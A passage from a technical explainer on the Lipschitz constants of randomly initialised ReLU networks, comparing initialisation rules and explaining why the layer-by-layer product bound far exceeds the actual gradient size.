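- Kaiming: √2 (1 + √(m/n))
- fan-out variant: √2 (1 + √(n/m))

For Glorot's rule, the result always lies between √2 and 2, because (√m + √n)² lies between m + n and 2(m + n). The result reaches 2 when the layer is square and approaches √2 when one side is much longer than the other. The Kaiming value grows without limit as the ratio of outputs to inputs increases.

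The table gives the typical gain, including the ReLU, followed by the worst-case gain.

| Rule | Variance | Square, 1024 to 1024 | Expanding, 256 to 1024 | Contracting, 1024 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/n | 0.71 and 2.00 | 1.41 and 3.00 | 0.35 and 1.50 |
| Glorot | 2/(m + n) | 0.71 and 2.00 | 0.89 and 1.90 | 0.45 and 1.90 |
| Kaiming | 2/n | 1.00 and 2.83 | 2.00 and 4.24 | 0.50 and 2.12 |
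| Fan-out variant | 2/m | 1.00 and 2.83 | 1.00 and 2.12 | 1.00 and 4.24 |
| PyTorch default | 1/(3n) | 0.41 and 1.15 | 0.82 and 1.73 | 0.20 and 0.87 |

In every column, the ratio of worst-case to typical gain is the same for all five rules. Changing the variance multiplies both gains by the same number, so their ratio, √2(1 + √(n/m)), depends only on the shape of the layer.

### Where 2√2 comes from

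In a large square layer with Kaiming initialisation, the largest singular value is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Because the ReLU switches off half the units, the weights have to be √2 times larger than in a linear network, which scales every singular value by √2. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the largest singular value of a large square Gaussian matrix is twice the root-mean-square one, whatever the activation.

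The √2 shrinks if the activation lets some of the negative signal through. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero, and He and colleagues show that the right variance is then 2/((1 + a²)n). The worst-case gain of a square layer becomes 2√(2/(1 + a²)), which falls from 2.83 at a = 0 to 2 at a = 1 (a linear activation).

Glorot and Bengio tracked the singular values of each layer's Jacobian in networks with 1000 units per layer, because they suspected that training becomes harder when these values are far from 1. The average singular value was about 0.8 under their rule and about 0.5 under an older rule with variance 1/(3n). The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts similar averages for the weight matrices alone, 0.85 and 0.49. It also predicts top singular values of 2 and 1.15, so the top singular value can be well above 1 even when the average is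 close to 1.

A square Kaiming layer with its ReLU can reach the worst-case gain. A square Gaussian matrix is almost surely invertible, so some input makes all its outputs positive. Near that input the ReLU changes nothing, so the layer stretches a small change along the top singular direction by a factor of 2.83.

Making the worst-case gain of a square layer 1 instead requires v = 1/(4n), an eighth of the Kaiming variance. The typical gain then drops to 0.35, and ten layers shrink an ordinary signal about 33,000-fold. With independent Gaussian weights, a square ReLU layer cannot have both gains equal to 1. Orthogonal matrices remove the factor of 2 because their singular values are all equal, but they must still be scaled by √2 to keep the typical gain at 1.

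### The default layer in PyTorch

Anyone who creates a fully connected layer in PyTorch without choosing an initialisation gets a much smaller variance than Kaiming's, even though the library calls its Kaiming routine. The call, in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear*, treats the activation as a leaky ReLU with slope a = √5. No one uses such a slope in practice, but it determines the variance:

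1. For a leaky ReLU, the routine uses the multiplier √(2/(1 + a²)), which is √(1/3) for a = √5.
2. It draws the weights uniformly between −b and b, where b is the multiplier times √(3/n). Here b = 1/√n.
3. A uniform distribution on this interval has variance b²/3, so v = 1/(3n).

The range agrees with PyTorch's *Linear* documentation page, which gives ±1/√n, and a comment in the source code confirms that the slope of √5 is there to produce it. The variance is a sixth of Kaiming's. The weights are uniform, but their top singular value has the same limit as that of Gaussian weights with equal variance, so it is about (1 + √(m/n))/√3. This is 1.15 for a square layer and less than 1 when a layer has fewer than about 54% as many outputs as inputs.

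This default goes back to a mistake in Torch, PyTorch's predecessor. Chintala (2014), one of Torch's developers, reported on Google+ that he had replaced the fixed standard deviation of 0.01 in AlexNet, an image classifier, with what he took to be the LeCun rule. The network then reached its usual error in 50 epochs instead of 90. Sander Dieleman replied that the code drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, whereas the rule sets their standard deviation to 1/√n. The standard deviation was therefore too small by a factor of √3. Chintala called this "a good bug", which the developers had kept because it worked slightly better in practice.

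PyTorch's default range for the initial weights of a linear layer comes from an older rule. A reply in the forum thread *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation* explains that the code was meant to follow Le Cun and colleagues, and that a Kaiming call with the right slope happens to give the same result. Glorot and Bengio had criticised this rule in 2010 for making gradients shrink from layer to layer.

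With this default, a small change in the input shrinks by a typical factor of √6 ≈ 2.45 in each square ReLU layer, or about 7,800-fold over ten layers. The signal does not vanish, because PyTorch also draws the biases uniformly from ±1/√n. If a square layer receives the input h, its output has an expected squared length of (‖h‖² + 1)/6, where the 1 comes from the biases. Over many layers this approaches 1/5 regardless of the input, so at the start of training the output of a deep default network depends mostly on its biases.

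## How do the layers combine, and why does the bound grow with depth and width?

Each square layer with Kaiming weights multiplies the product bound by about 2.83, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. It usually grows with width too, at a rate that depends on how the weight variance scales with width.

### The product bound

The proof follows one small change through the network. Take an input x and a unit vector v, the direction in which the input moves. To first order, the output moves by J(x)v, where

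J(x) = W_L D_L(x) ⋯ W₁ D₁(x) W₀.

We can apply these factors to v one at a time, from right to left.

1. W₀ turns v into a vector of length at most s_max(W₀).
2. The activation mask D₁(x) sets some entries of this vector to zero and keeps the rest. That cannot make a vector longer, so the top singular value of a mask is at most 1.
3. W₁ stretches the result by at most s_max(W₁), the next mask again does not lengthen it, and so on up to W_L.

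The length of J(x)v is therefore at most the product of the top singular values. This product depends on neither x nor v, so it limits the top singular value of every Jacobian. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of those values, which gives the product bound:

Lip(f) ≤ s_max(W_L) · s_max(W_{L−1}) · … · s_max(W₀).

The second step makes the bound easy to compute. Once we replace every mask by the number 1, we no longer need to know which units are on at which input. The biases drop out for the same reason.

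Scaman and Virmaux credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first bound of this kind for neural networks. The original argument uses no derivatives, so inputs where the ReLU has a kink need no special treatment. Since ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a hidden layer with matrix W multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most s_max(W). Applying this layer by layer gives the same product. Szegedy and colleagues listed the factors for the eight weight layers of a trained AlexNet, which range from 2.75 to 11 and have a product of about 790,000.

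Both arguments are cases of a general rule that Luo and colleagues prove in their survey. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of its parts, and it can be much less. For example, suppose one map triples only the first coordinate of a vector in the plane and the next map triples only the second. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the product is 9, but their composition triples every vector and therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 3.

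If we know only the top singular values of the weights, we cannot improve on the product bound in general. Suppose every hidden matrix is s times the identity, and the inputs and biases are positive. Then every unit stays active, and each layer stretches every change by exactly s. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that a substantially tighter bound needs extra structural or statistical assumptions. One such assumption is that the weights are Gaussian, but the product bound uses it only to find the size of each factor.

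The proof also requires the activation to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Tanh and leaky ReLU meet this condition. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so we can divide each hidden layer's factor by four. Normalisation layers, which rescale a signal according to its own size or spread, can violate the condition. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks with such layers in which every weight matrix is orthogonal. The product of the top singular values is therefore 1, but the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth.

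### The average over random weights

For Gaussian weights we can replace each top singular value by its known size. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, state the result as their Theorem 1 (a second theorem covers convolutions). Take a network with n weight matrices and layer sizes h₀, h₁, …, h_n, and let the weights of layer j be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_j. If the activations have Lipschitz constant at most 1, then

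E[Lip(f)] ≤ ∏ σ_j (√h_{j−1} + √h_j), with the product running over j = 1, …, n.

In the notation used so far, n is L + 1, h₀ is d, the hidden sizes are all N and h_n is 1. The theorem bounds the average over draws of the weights. The printed formula has no expectation sign, but the theorem's wording makes the expectation clear.

The proof takes three steps:

E[Lip(f)] ≤ E[∏ s_max(W_j)] = ∏ E[s_max(W_j)] ≤ ∏ σ_j (√h_{j−1} + √h_j).

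The first inequality is the product bound, which holds for every draw of the weights. The equality holds because the layers' weights are independent, so the average of the product of their largest singular values is the product of the averages. The last inequality comes from applying Gordon's inequality to each matrix.

To see why independence matters, suppose a layer's factor is 2 or 4 with equal probability, so that its average is 3. The product of two independent layers' factors is 4, 8, 8 or 16, and the average is 9, which is 3 squared. If the second layer reuses the first layer's matrix, as recurrent networks do from step to step, the product is 4 or 16 and the average is 10. Gordon's inequality, which bounds the average of each factor, would then not be enough to bound the average of the product. In wide layers the difference is tiny, because the top singular value hardly varies. With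 nine copies of a single 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, the average product would be about 0.003% higher than with nine independent matrices.

The order of the steps also matters. The factors of the Jacobian are not independent, since each layer's mask depends on the weights of all the layers before it. The proof therefore removes the masks first and then averages over the remaining matrices, which are independent.

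Huang and colleagues do not spell out the independence step, but Zhou and Schoellig (2019) do in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, which proved the same formula two years earlier for weights that share one variance across all layers. Zhou and Schoellig treated a large Lipschitz constant as a sign that a network can represent complicated functions, whereas Huang and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragility. Zhou and Schoellig also drew weights of variance 1 for networks of various widths and depths, and found that the formula closely matched the product of the actual top singular values.

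### A worked example

A Kaiming-initialised network with d = 100 inputs, L = 10 hidden layers of N = 10,000 units each, and one output has eleven weight matrices.

- The first matrix expands 100 inputs to 10,000 units, and its weights have variance 2/100. Its factor is √2(1 + √(N/d)) = 11√2 ≈ 15.6.
- The nine square matrices between hidden layers contribute 2√2 each, or (2√2)⁹ ≈ 11,585 together.
- The output matrix is a single row of 10,000 weights with variance 2/10,000. The top singular value of a row is its length, here about √2 ≈ 1.41. (The theorem's formula gives 1.43, because it adds a 1 for the single output.)

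The product bound is therefore 15.6 × (2√2)⁹ × 1.41, or about 255,000.

With the Tracy–Widom corrections, the product of the eleven largest singular values averages about 252,000 across random draws of the weights. Its standard deviation is about 2,000, mostly because the length of the output row is random. For a guarantee, we can apply the Gaussian tail bound with t = 4 to every matrix. The chance that any of the eleven values exceeds its limit is then at most 11e⁻⁸, or 0.4%. If none does, their product is below 332,000, so the network's Lipschitz constant is below 332,000 with a probability of more than 99.6%.

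The bound of 255,000 is valid but very weak. It allows a shift of 0.01 in the input to move the output by up to 2,550, while the output is typically only about 1.4 when the 100 inputs are each about 1 in size.

### Depth

For Kaiming weights and one output, we can collect the factors into a single formula:

product bound ≈ 2 (1 + √(N/d)) (2√2)^(L−1).

Each extra hidden layer adds one square matrix and multiplies the bound by 2.83. Two extra layers multiply it by 8, and going from ten hidden layers to twenty multiplies it by 32,768. Kaiming initialisation keeps the typical gain of each layer at 1, so ordinary signals do not grow with depth. The bound grows because it is the product of the layers' worst-case gains, as if each matrix received the direction it stretches most.

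The growth is exponential because the interior factor is greater than 1, and its rate depends on the initialisation. The table gives the same network's product bound under each initialisation rule from the previous section.

| Rule | Factor of each interior layer | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out variant | 2.83 | 1,800,000 |
| Kaiming | 2.83 | 255,000 |
| LeCun | 2.00 | 5,600 |
| Glorot | 2.00 | 1,100 |
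| PyTorch default | 1.15 | 13 |

The smaller weights in a PyTorch default network shrink its ordinary responses to the input by about as much as they shrink the bound, so a bound 20,000 times smaller than a Kaiming network's does not make it 20,000 times more stable.

Under the LeCun rule, each extra layer doubles the bound but typically multiplies a change by 0.71, so typical changes shrink with depth. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on the average response to random perturbations in networks trained in the lazy regime. Under the LeCun rule, this limit shrinks by a factor of √2 with each extra layer.

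Khromov and Singh report a product bound of about 10²⁷ for an untrained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, and attribute its size to exponential growth with depth. This is equivalent to multiplying by about 3.5 at each of the 50 layers.

### Width

The formula of Huang and colleagues contains the square root of every layer size and the standard deviations σ_j. Most initialisation rules reduce σ_j as layers get wider, so widening a layer does not necessarily raise the bound. There are three cases.

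If the weights' standard deviation σ stays fixed as the width N grows, each square layer contributes a factor of 2σ√N. The first and last layers also grow like √N once N is much larger than d, so the whole bound grows like N^((L+1)/2), or N^5.5 for ten hidden layers. With σ = 0.01, a common choice before variance scaling, the example network has a product bound of about 560. Doubling its width to 20,000 raises the bound to about 25,000.

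Zhou and Schoellig study this setting and conclude that the bound grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. The bound grows with depth only if σ exceeds 1/(2√N), which makes the interior factor greater than 1. For σ = 0.01, this requires a width above 2,500.

Under **Kaiming initialisation**, each square layer contributes a factor of 2√2 and the output row contributes √2, whatever the width. Only the first layer's factor, √2(1 + √(N/d)), depends on N. Its weights have variance 2/d, set by the number of inputs, so widening the first hidden layer adds rows without making the weights smaller. The factor therefore grows like √N, and so does the bound. Doubling the width of the example network to 20,000 raises its bound from 255,000 to about 351,000.

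In the fan-out variant, the first-layer weights have variance 2/N, and the layer's factor √2(1 + √(d/N)) falls slowly towards √2 as N grows. The output weights have variance 1, so the output row has length √N, or 100 in the example. The bound is 1.8 million, which is √(d/2) ≈ 7.07 times the Kaiming bound. This ratio doesn't depend on N, so the two bounds grow with width at the same rate.

The same √N can appear in the first layer under one convention and in the last layer under the other, but in both cases it comes from the output row. A row of N random weights typically stretches a fixed vector √N times less than it stretches a vector pointing along the row. Under Kaiming initialisation, the first layer and its ReLU lengthen a typical change in the input by √(N/d), and the output row then multiplies its length by about √(2/N). The N cancels, so the typical gain of the whole network is √(2/d)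 at any width, which is 0.14 in the example. The product bound includes the first layer's expansion but assumes that the change reaches the output row pointing exactly along it, so the √N doesn't cancel.

Geuchen and colleagues note that √N is sharp for the output layer alone, but that multiplying it by a bound for the hidden layers still gives a poor bound for wide networks. Their own upper bound for the whole network grows with width only through the square root of a logarithm.

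The next table varies the width and depth of the example network, with Kaiming weights and 100 inputs.

| Hidden layers | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22 | 202 |
| 5 | 256 | 1,408 | 12,928 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 255,000 | 2.3 million |
| 20 | 1.5 billion | 8.4 billion | 77 billion |

Widening the layers from 10,000 units to a million raises the bound about ninefold, while adding two hidden layers raises it eightfold.

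### Do wider networks start with a larger bound?

Huang and colleagues infer from their theorem that wider and deeper networks change their output more when the input changes. The bound grows exponentially with depth under all the rules above. For width, every layer adds to the growth only if the weight variance stays fixed, and few people initialise networks that way now. With Kaiming weights, widening the hidden layers while keeping the number of inputs fixed still makes the bound grow, but only like √N at any depth.

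Even this depends on what exactly we widen. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the hidden layers, N/d is constant and the Kaiming bound stays the same. Suppose instead that we change a single interior layer from N units to M. The two matrices on either side of it then contribute

2 (1 + √(M/N)) (1 + √(N/M)).

This equals 8 when M = N and 9 when M = 4N or M = N/4. Narrowing one layer therefore raises the bound as much as widening it by the same factor.

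*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) uses neural tangent kernel theory, rather than the product bound, to argue that wider networks have larger local Lipschitz constants, meaning constants that apply near a given input. Zhu and colleagues simplify its result to the order of √(mL) for networks of width m and depth L. This again grows with the square root of width, but it grows far more slowly with depth than the product bound does.

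A larger upper bound does not by itself show that the Lipschitz constant is larger. Zhou and Schoellig tried to address this with a lower bound, the top singular value of the product W_L ⋯ W₀, which is the Lipschitz constant of the linear network left after removing the activations. Their conjectured approximate formula for this value also grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with width when the weight variance is fixed and large enough.

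For ReLU networks, however, the linear network does not give a valid lower bound. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but removing the ReLUs gives x − (−x) = 2x, which has a constant of 2. Geuchen and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for one hidden layer, where the ReLU network always has at least half the constant of the linear one. This guarantee fails with two hidden layers. They give an example with one unit per layer in which the ReLU network is constant, and so has a Lipschitz constant of 0, while the linear network is not constant.

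Zhou and Schoellig also ran an experiment in which the size of the product bound was a poor guide to how an individual network behaved. They placed random networks with weights of variance 1 in a simulated control system, which is guaranteed to be stable if the network's Lipschitz constant is below a known limit. They arranged 300 hidden units in five different shapes and drew 50 networks of each shape. Only the shape with one hidden layer had an estimated bound below the limit. All its draws were stable, but so were all the draws with three layers of 100 units. With 30 layers of 10 units, the formula gives a bound of about 10²⁴ (assuming two inputs and two outputs, to match the two-dimensional system), yet 32% of the draws were still stable. Trading width for depth did make instability more common, as the formula suggests.

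## Why is the product bound so far above the sensitivity at a given input?

The example network (100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 10,000 units, one output, Kaiming weights) has a product bound of about 255,000, but its gradient at any one input has a length of only about 1.4. The two could be equal only if each layer's most-stretched output pointed in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and independent random layers almost never line up this way.

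### Two matrices

If W₁ and W₂ are N by N Gaussian matrices whose entries have variance 1/N, each multiplies the length of a fixed vector by about 1. Each has a top singular value of about 2, so the product bound for W₂W₁ is about 4.

Let v be the unit vector that W₁ stretches most. W₁v has length 2, and its direction depends only on W₁. Since W₂ is independent of W₁, it multiplies the length of W₁v by about 1, as it would for any fixed vector. The result has length about 2, whereas the product bound is 4.

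To reach 4, W₁v would have to point along the direction that W₂ stretches most. Rotating a Gaussian matrix does not change its distribution, so this direction is equally likely to point anywhere. The cosine of the angle between two independent random directions in N dimensions is typically about 1/√N, so for large N they are nearly perpendicular. For N = 10,000 the typical cosine is 0.01, and the chance of a cosine beyond 0.1 is less than 1 in 10²¹.

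The norm (top singular value) of W₂W₁ is about 2.60, somewhat more than 2. A Gaussian matrix has many singular values close to its largest, so W₁ stretches some directions fairly well and sends them to directions that W₂ also stretches fairly well.

Scaman and Virmaux point out that in a network with activations, the product bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the top output direction of one matrix onto the top input direction of the next. A mask can only set entries to zero, which limits how well it can align these directions. For two independent random unit vectors, they show that even the most favourable mask raises the inner product only to 1/π, or about 0.32. They conclude that the product bound can be too large by a factor of up to π per activation layer. This estimate assumes that each matrix has one singular value far above the rest. Gaussian matrices do not, so here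 we need the whole set of singular values. The estimate also assumes that the singular vectors of different layers are independent. Luo and colleagues note that this independence fails in real networks, but it holds for Gaussian weights before training.

### The Fuss–Catalan law

For a product of L independent N by N Gaussian matrices with entry variance 1/N, the squared norm approaches

(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L

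as N grows. This equals (L + 1)(1 + 1/L)^L, and the second factor approaches e ≈ 2.718, so the squared norm is roughly e(L + 1). The square of the product bound is 4^L. For ten matrices, the norm is about 5.3 and the product bound is 1,024. The tenth matrix raises the norm by 5% but doubles the product bound. The average growth per matrix, which is the Lth root of the norm, tends to 1 as L increases, as *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) shows.

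The formula comes from the Fuss–Catalan law, which describes the singular values of a product in the way that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes those of a single matrix. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, found an explicit density for every L. The law is easier to state through its moments. The kth moment is the average of the kth powers of the squared singular values, and for large N it equals the Fuss–Catalan number

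C((L + 1)k, k) / (Lk + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For L = 1 the first four moments are 1, 2, 5 and 14, and the law is the Marchenko–Pastur law for square matrices. For any L, the first moment is 1 and the second is L + 1.

The first moment is 1 because the product preserves the mean squared length of a fixed vector. We can find the second moment by multiplying by one matrix at a time. Let P be the product so far, with second moment m, and let W be the next matrix. The fourth powers of the singular values of WP add up to the sum of the squared entries of (WP)(WP)ᵀ.

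- The N diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows of WP. Each is close to 1, so their squares add up to about N.
- The off-diagonal entries are dot products of different rows. Each has mean 0 and variance m/N, and there are about N² of them, so their squares add up to about mN.

Dividing the total by N gives a new second moment of m + 1, so each independent layer adds a fixed amount to the spread of the squared singular values instead of multiplying it.

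High moments depend mostly on the largest singular values, so the kth root of the kth moment approaches the upper end of the distribution as k grows. Applying Stirling's approximation to the Fuss–Catalan numbers gives a limit of (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. For L = 1 the limit is 4, the square of the top singular value of a single matrix.

As with a single matrix, the law describes only proportions, so it would allow a few singular values to lie above this edge. *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value* (Nait Saada and Naderi, 2024) proves that none do in the limit. The kth power of the largest squared singular value is at most the sum of the kth powers of all N squared singular values, which is N times the kth moment. Taking the kth root of this bound turns the factor N into its kth root, which is close to 1 if k is a large multiple of log N. An exact formula for matrices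 of finite size shows that the moments still behave like Fuss–Catalan numbers for such large k.

The singular values of the Lth power of a single Gaussian matrix follow the same law as those of a product of L different ones, according to *Generating random density matrices* (2010). The direction that a Gaussian matrix stretches most is unrelated to the direction of the resulting output, so repeating the matrix does not align each output with the direction stretched most at the next step. Alternating W with its transpose does, because Wᵀ stretches W's most-stretched output the most. The product of five copies of WᵀW has a norm of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which equals the product bound.

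### What the masks change

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated how the singular values of the Jacobian at a given input, masks included, are distributed in very wide networks. They wanted to know which initialisations keep all the singular values close to 1. Gaussian weights do not. With L ReLU layers of N units, N inputs and weights of variance 2/N, the largest squared singular value is about 2eL for large L. The largest singular value itself therefore grows like √L. (The paper says at one point that it grows linearly, but the formula gives linear growth only for its square.)

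Their method is free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose singular vectors are unrelated to one another. The theory assigns each matrix a function called the S-transform, and the S-transform of a product is the product of the S-transforms. Their equations also give the value at any depth: the largest squared singular value is the minimum of

(1 + 1/z)(1 + 2z)^L

over positive z. If we remove the masks and use variance 1/N, the second factor becomes (1 + z)^L. The minimum is then at z = 1/L and equals the Fuss–Catalan edge.

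| Layers | Linear, variance 1/N: norm | Product bound | ReLU, variance 2/N: Jacobian norm at one input | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 4 | 3.33 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 32 | 5.22 | 181 |
| 10 | 5.34 | 1,024 | 7.38 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 7.46 | 1.05 million | 10.4 | 1.07 billion |

The ReLU norms are close to the linear ones because units that are off contribute nothing to the Jacobian, so we can delete them. About half the units are on, which leaves a linear network with about N/2 units per layer. Its weights have variance 2/N, which is 1 divided by the new width, just as in the linear case. The ReLU norms are a little larger only because the first matrix keeps all N inputs while losing half its rows, so its non-zero squared singular values average 2 instead of 1.

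This argument treats the masks as independent of the weights, but the network computes each mask from the weights. Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, noted that the known theorems of free probability did not cover this case and gave a proof for wide networks with Gaussian weights. The proof replaces the number each unit receives with a Gaussian variable independent of the weights, and shows that the limiting distribution of the singular values stays the same. Roughly, a mask depends on the matrix W before it only through the vector Wh, where h is that layer's input. Wh fixes what W does to one direction out of N and leaves W fully random on the others.

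Pastur's theorem assumes a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU, and it describes the overall distribution of singular values rather than the largest one. A sequel by Pastur and Slavin (2020) allows non-Gaussian weights. It also outlines an extension to activations that grow no faster than a polynomial, provided the weights have enough finite moments.

For ReLU there is an exact result at every width. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the singular values of the Jacobian at a fixed input have the same distribution as if fair coin flips, independent of the weights, had set the masks. The proof extends the sign-reversal argument behind the typical gain:

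1. Multiply all the weights into a unit, and its bias, by a random sign. A coin flip then decides whether the unit is on, whatever the sizes of the weights.
2. Multiply the weights leaving the unit by a second random sign. This makes the coin flips independent of the matrices that remain in the product.

Doing this for every unit, layer by layer, makes all the masks independent of the weights and of each other. We can then delete the inactive units and apply the theorems about Gaussian products to what is left.

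Some proofs about training depend on this slow growth. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) avoids the exponential growth of a layer-by-layer bound by analysing the stacked layers together.

### Few inputs in wide layers

Each norm in the table is the most a layer can stretch a change in any direction in N-dimensional space. The example network has only 100 inputs, so small changes around a given input span at most 100 dimensions of each 10,000-dimensional hidden layer. Wide layers nearly preserve the length of changes confined to so few dimensions.

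*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) proves this for networks without activations. Its argument also shows where the √L comes from when the weights are scaled so that each layer has a typical gain of 1.

1. For one fixed vector, the product of L layers changes the length by at most 10%, except with a probability that is exponentially small in N/L.
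2. Now choose a group of coordinates, containing a small constant times N/L of them. A net for the unit vectors in this group has few enough points that the estimate from step 1 holds for all of them at once. The product therefore stretches every vector in the group by at most a constant factor.
3. A general vector is a sum of pieces from roughly L such groups. In the worst case all the stretched pieces point the same way, which makes the sum longer by a factor of order √L.

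The first two steps are enough when the number of inputs is small compared with N/L. A finer net then brings the stretch factors close to 1 in every direction.

In the example, N/L is 1,000 and there are 100 inputs. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Singular Values of Products* (Alexeev and Götze, 2010) derives the limiting law for rectangular matrices without masks, and the calculation of Pennington and colleagues extends in the same way. For the ten hidden layers together, it gives a root-mean-square stretch factor of √(N/d) = 10, all of which comes from the first layer. The factors for individual directions range from 6.0 to 14.9. With a million units per layer instead of 10,000, the root-mean-square factor would be 100, and all the individual factors would lie within 5% of it.

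For comparison, the product bound for the same ten hidden layers is about 180,000.

### The gradient at one input

We can now calculate the length of the gradient at an input chosen before the weights. (An input chosen after seeing the weights may have a longer gradient.) The gradient is the transpose of the Jacobian,

W₀ᵀ D₁ W₁ᵀ D₂ ⋯ W₉ᵀ D₁₀ W₁₀ᵀ,

and we apply the factors from right to left, starting at the output.

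1. The output row has a length of about √2. The mask D₁₀ removes about half of the squared length, which leaves a vector of length 1.
2. W₉ᵀ is independent of this vector and lengthens it by a factor of about √2. The mask D₉ removes half of the squared length again, so the length returns to 1. The same happens at each of the other eight square matrices.
3. W₀ᵀ turns the result into a vector of 100 numbers. Its entries have variance 2/100, so it multiplies the squared length by about 100 × 2/100 = 2.

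The gradient's length is therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41. This is consistent with the whole network's typical gain of 0.14 for a fixed direction, because the gradient is √100 = 10 times as long as the root-mean-square response to a unit change.

This result doesn't depend on the width or the depth, as long as the depth is small compared with the width. The length varies by about 8% from one draw of the weights to the next. In Hanin and Nica's formula, each hidden layer of N units adds 5/N to the variance of the logarithm of the squared length, so ten layers of 10,000 units add 0.005. The final step adds more, about 2/100 = 0.02, because it produces only 100 random numbers.

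### From 255,000 to 1.4

The product bound is about 180,000 times the length of this gradient. We can divide the gap among the three causes by correcting the bound one step at a time.

| Estimate | Value | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 255,000 | |
| After allowing for misalignment of the square matrices | 2,530 | 101 |
| After adding the masks | 58 | 44 |
| After allowing for few inputs and a single output | 1.41 | 41 |

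The nine square matrices contribute a factor of 11,585 to the bound. The Fuss–Catalan formula gives a norm of only 115 for their product, and using this norm instead lowers the total bound to 2,530.

Deleting the inactive units reduces the norm of this product from 115 to 5.1. It also reduces the norm of the first layer from 15.6 to 11.4 and the length of the output row from 1.41 to 1. Multiplying the three new values gives 58.

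This figure still assumes that the change leaves the first layer in the direction that the nine square matrices stretch most, and leaves those matrices aligned exactly with the output row. With only 100 inputs, the changes that reach the square matrices span too few directions to come close to the most-stretched one, or to match more than a small part of the output row. The true value is therefore lower, at 1.41.

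The factor we attribute to each of the last two causes depends on which we account for first. If we start with the few inputs and the single output, they contribute a factor of 56 and the masks contribute 32, which is √2 for each of the ten masks.

In deeper networks, misalignment contributes most to the gap. With twenty hidden layers instead of ten, it accounts for a factor of about 72,000 and the masks for about 1,400. The factor from having few inputs and a single output rises only to 59.

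## What is the true Lipschitz constant of a wide random ReLU network?

The gradient has length 1.41 at an input we chose before drawing the weights. The Lipschitz constant bounds the gradient's length at every input, so 1.41 is a lower bound on it. So far we know only that the example network's constant lies between about 1.41 and the product bound of 255,000.

For very wide networks with zero biases, the true constant is near the lower end. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Dirksen and colleagues prove a result that puts it at order √ln(eL) under Kaiming initialisation, where ln(eL) = 1 + ln L. "Of order" means that the constant lies between two multiples of this expression that do not depend on d, N or L. The expression is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred.

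The proofs use the fan-out variant. In that convention, the example network's gradient at a fixed input has length √d = 10, and the theorem gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(d ln(eL)).

### Searching over inputs and directions

When the input moves a small step from x in the unit direction z, the hidden layers turn this step into a vector v of N numbers, and the output changes by the dot product W_L·v, both measured per unit of step length. If the hidden weights are fixed and only the output row W_L is random, then for one fixed choice of x and z, W_L·v is Gaussian, with standard deviation equal to the length of v, which is typically about 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of W_L·v over all x and z.

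The largest of M independent standard Gaussians is about √(2 ln M). The Lipschitz constant therefore depends on how long the vectors v can get and how many of them are clearly different. At a single input, the directions z alone give a number of vectors exponential in d, so the maximum is of order √d, which is the length of the gradient. Varying x changes the masks, which adds more vectors.

A network with L = 10 layers of N = 10,000 units has 2^100,000 conceivable on-off patterns (masks), or about 10^30,103, but its inputs can produce only a small fraction of them. For inputs with d dimensions, Geuchen and colleagues show that the number of patterns is at most (eN/(d+1))^(L(d+1)) when N is greater than d + 2. With d = 100, this bound is about 10^2,454.

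### Bounds that count every mask

Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use such a count to bound the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers alone, without the output row. They assume zero biases and treat the depth as fixed. For one mask pattern, a net argument limits the top singular value of the Jacobian. Adding up the failure probabilities over all patterns then covers every input. If the layer sizes are n₀, …, n_k and the weights in layer l have variance β_l², the squared Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at most a constant times

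(n₀ n₁ ⋯ n_k / min n_l) · (ln n₁ ⋯ ln n_{k−1}) · (β₁² ⋯ β_k²).

This improves on the product bound when wide and narrow layers alternate. For layers of 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 and 100 units, each of the four matrices contributes roughly its larger dimension to the square of the product bound, so their product is about 10^16 before the variances are included. The first bracket above is 10^12, so the bound on the constant itself is 100 times lower, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a result for networks with a single wide layer, where this difference matters.

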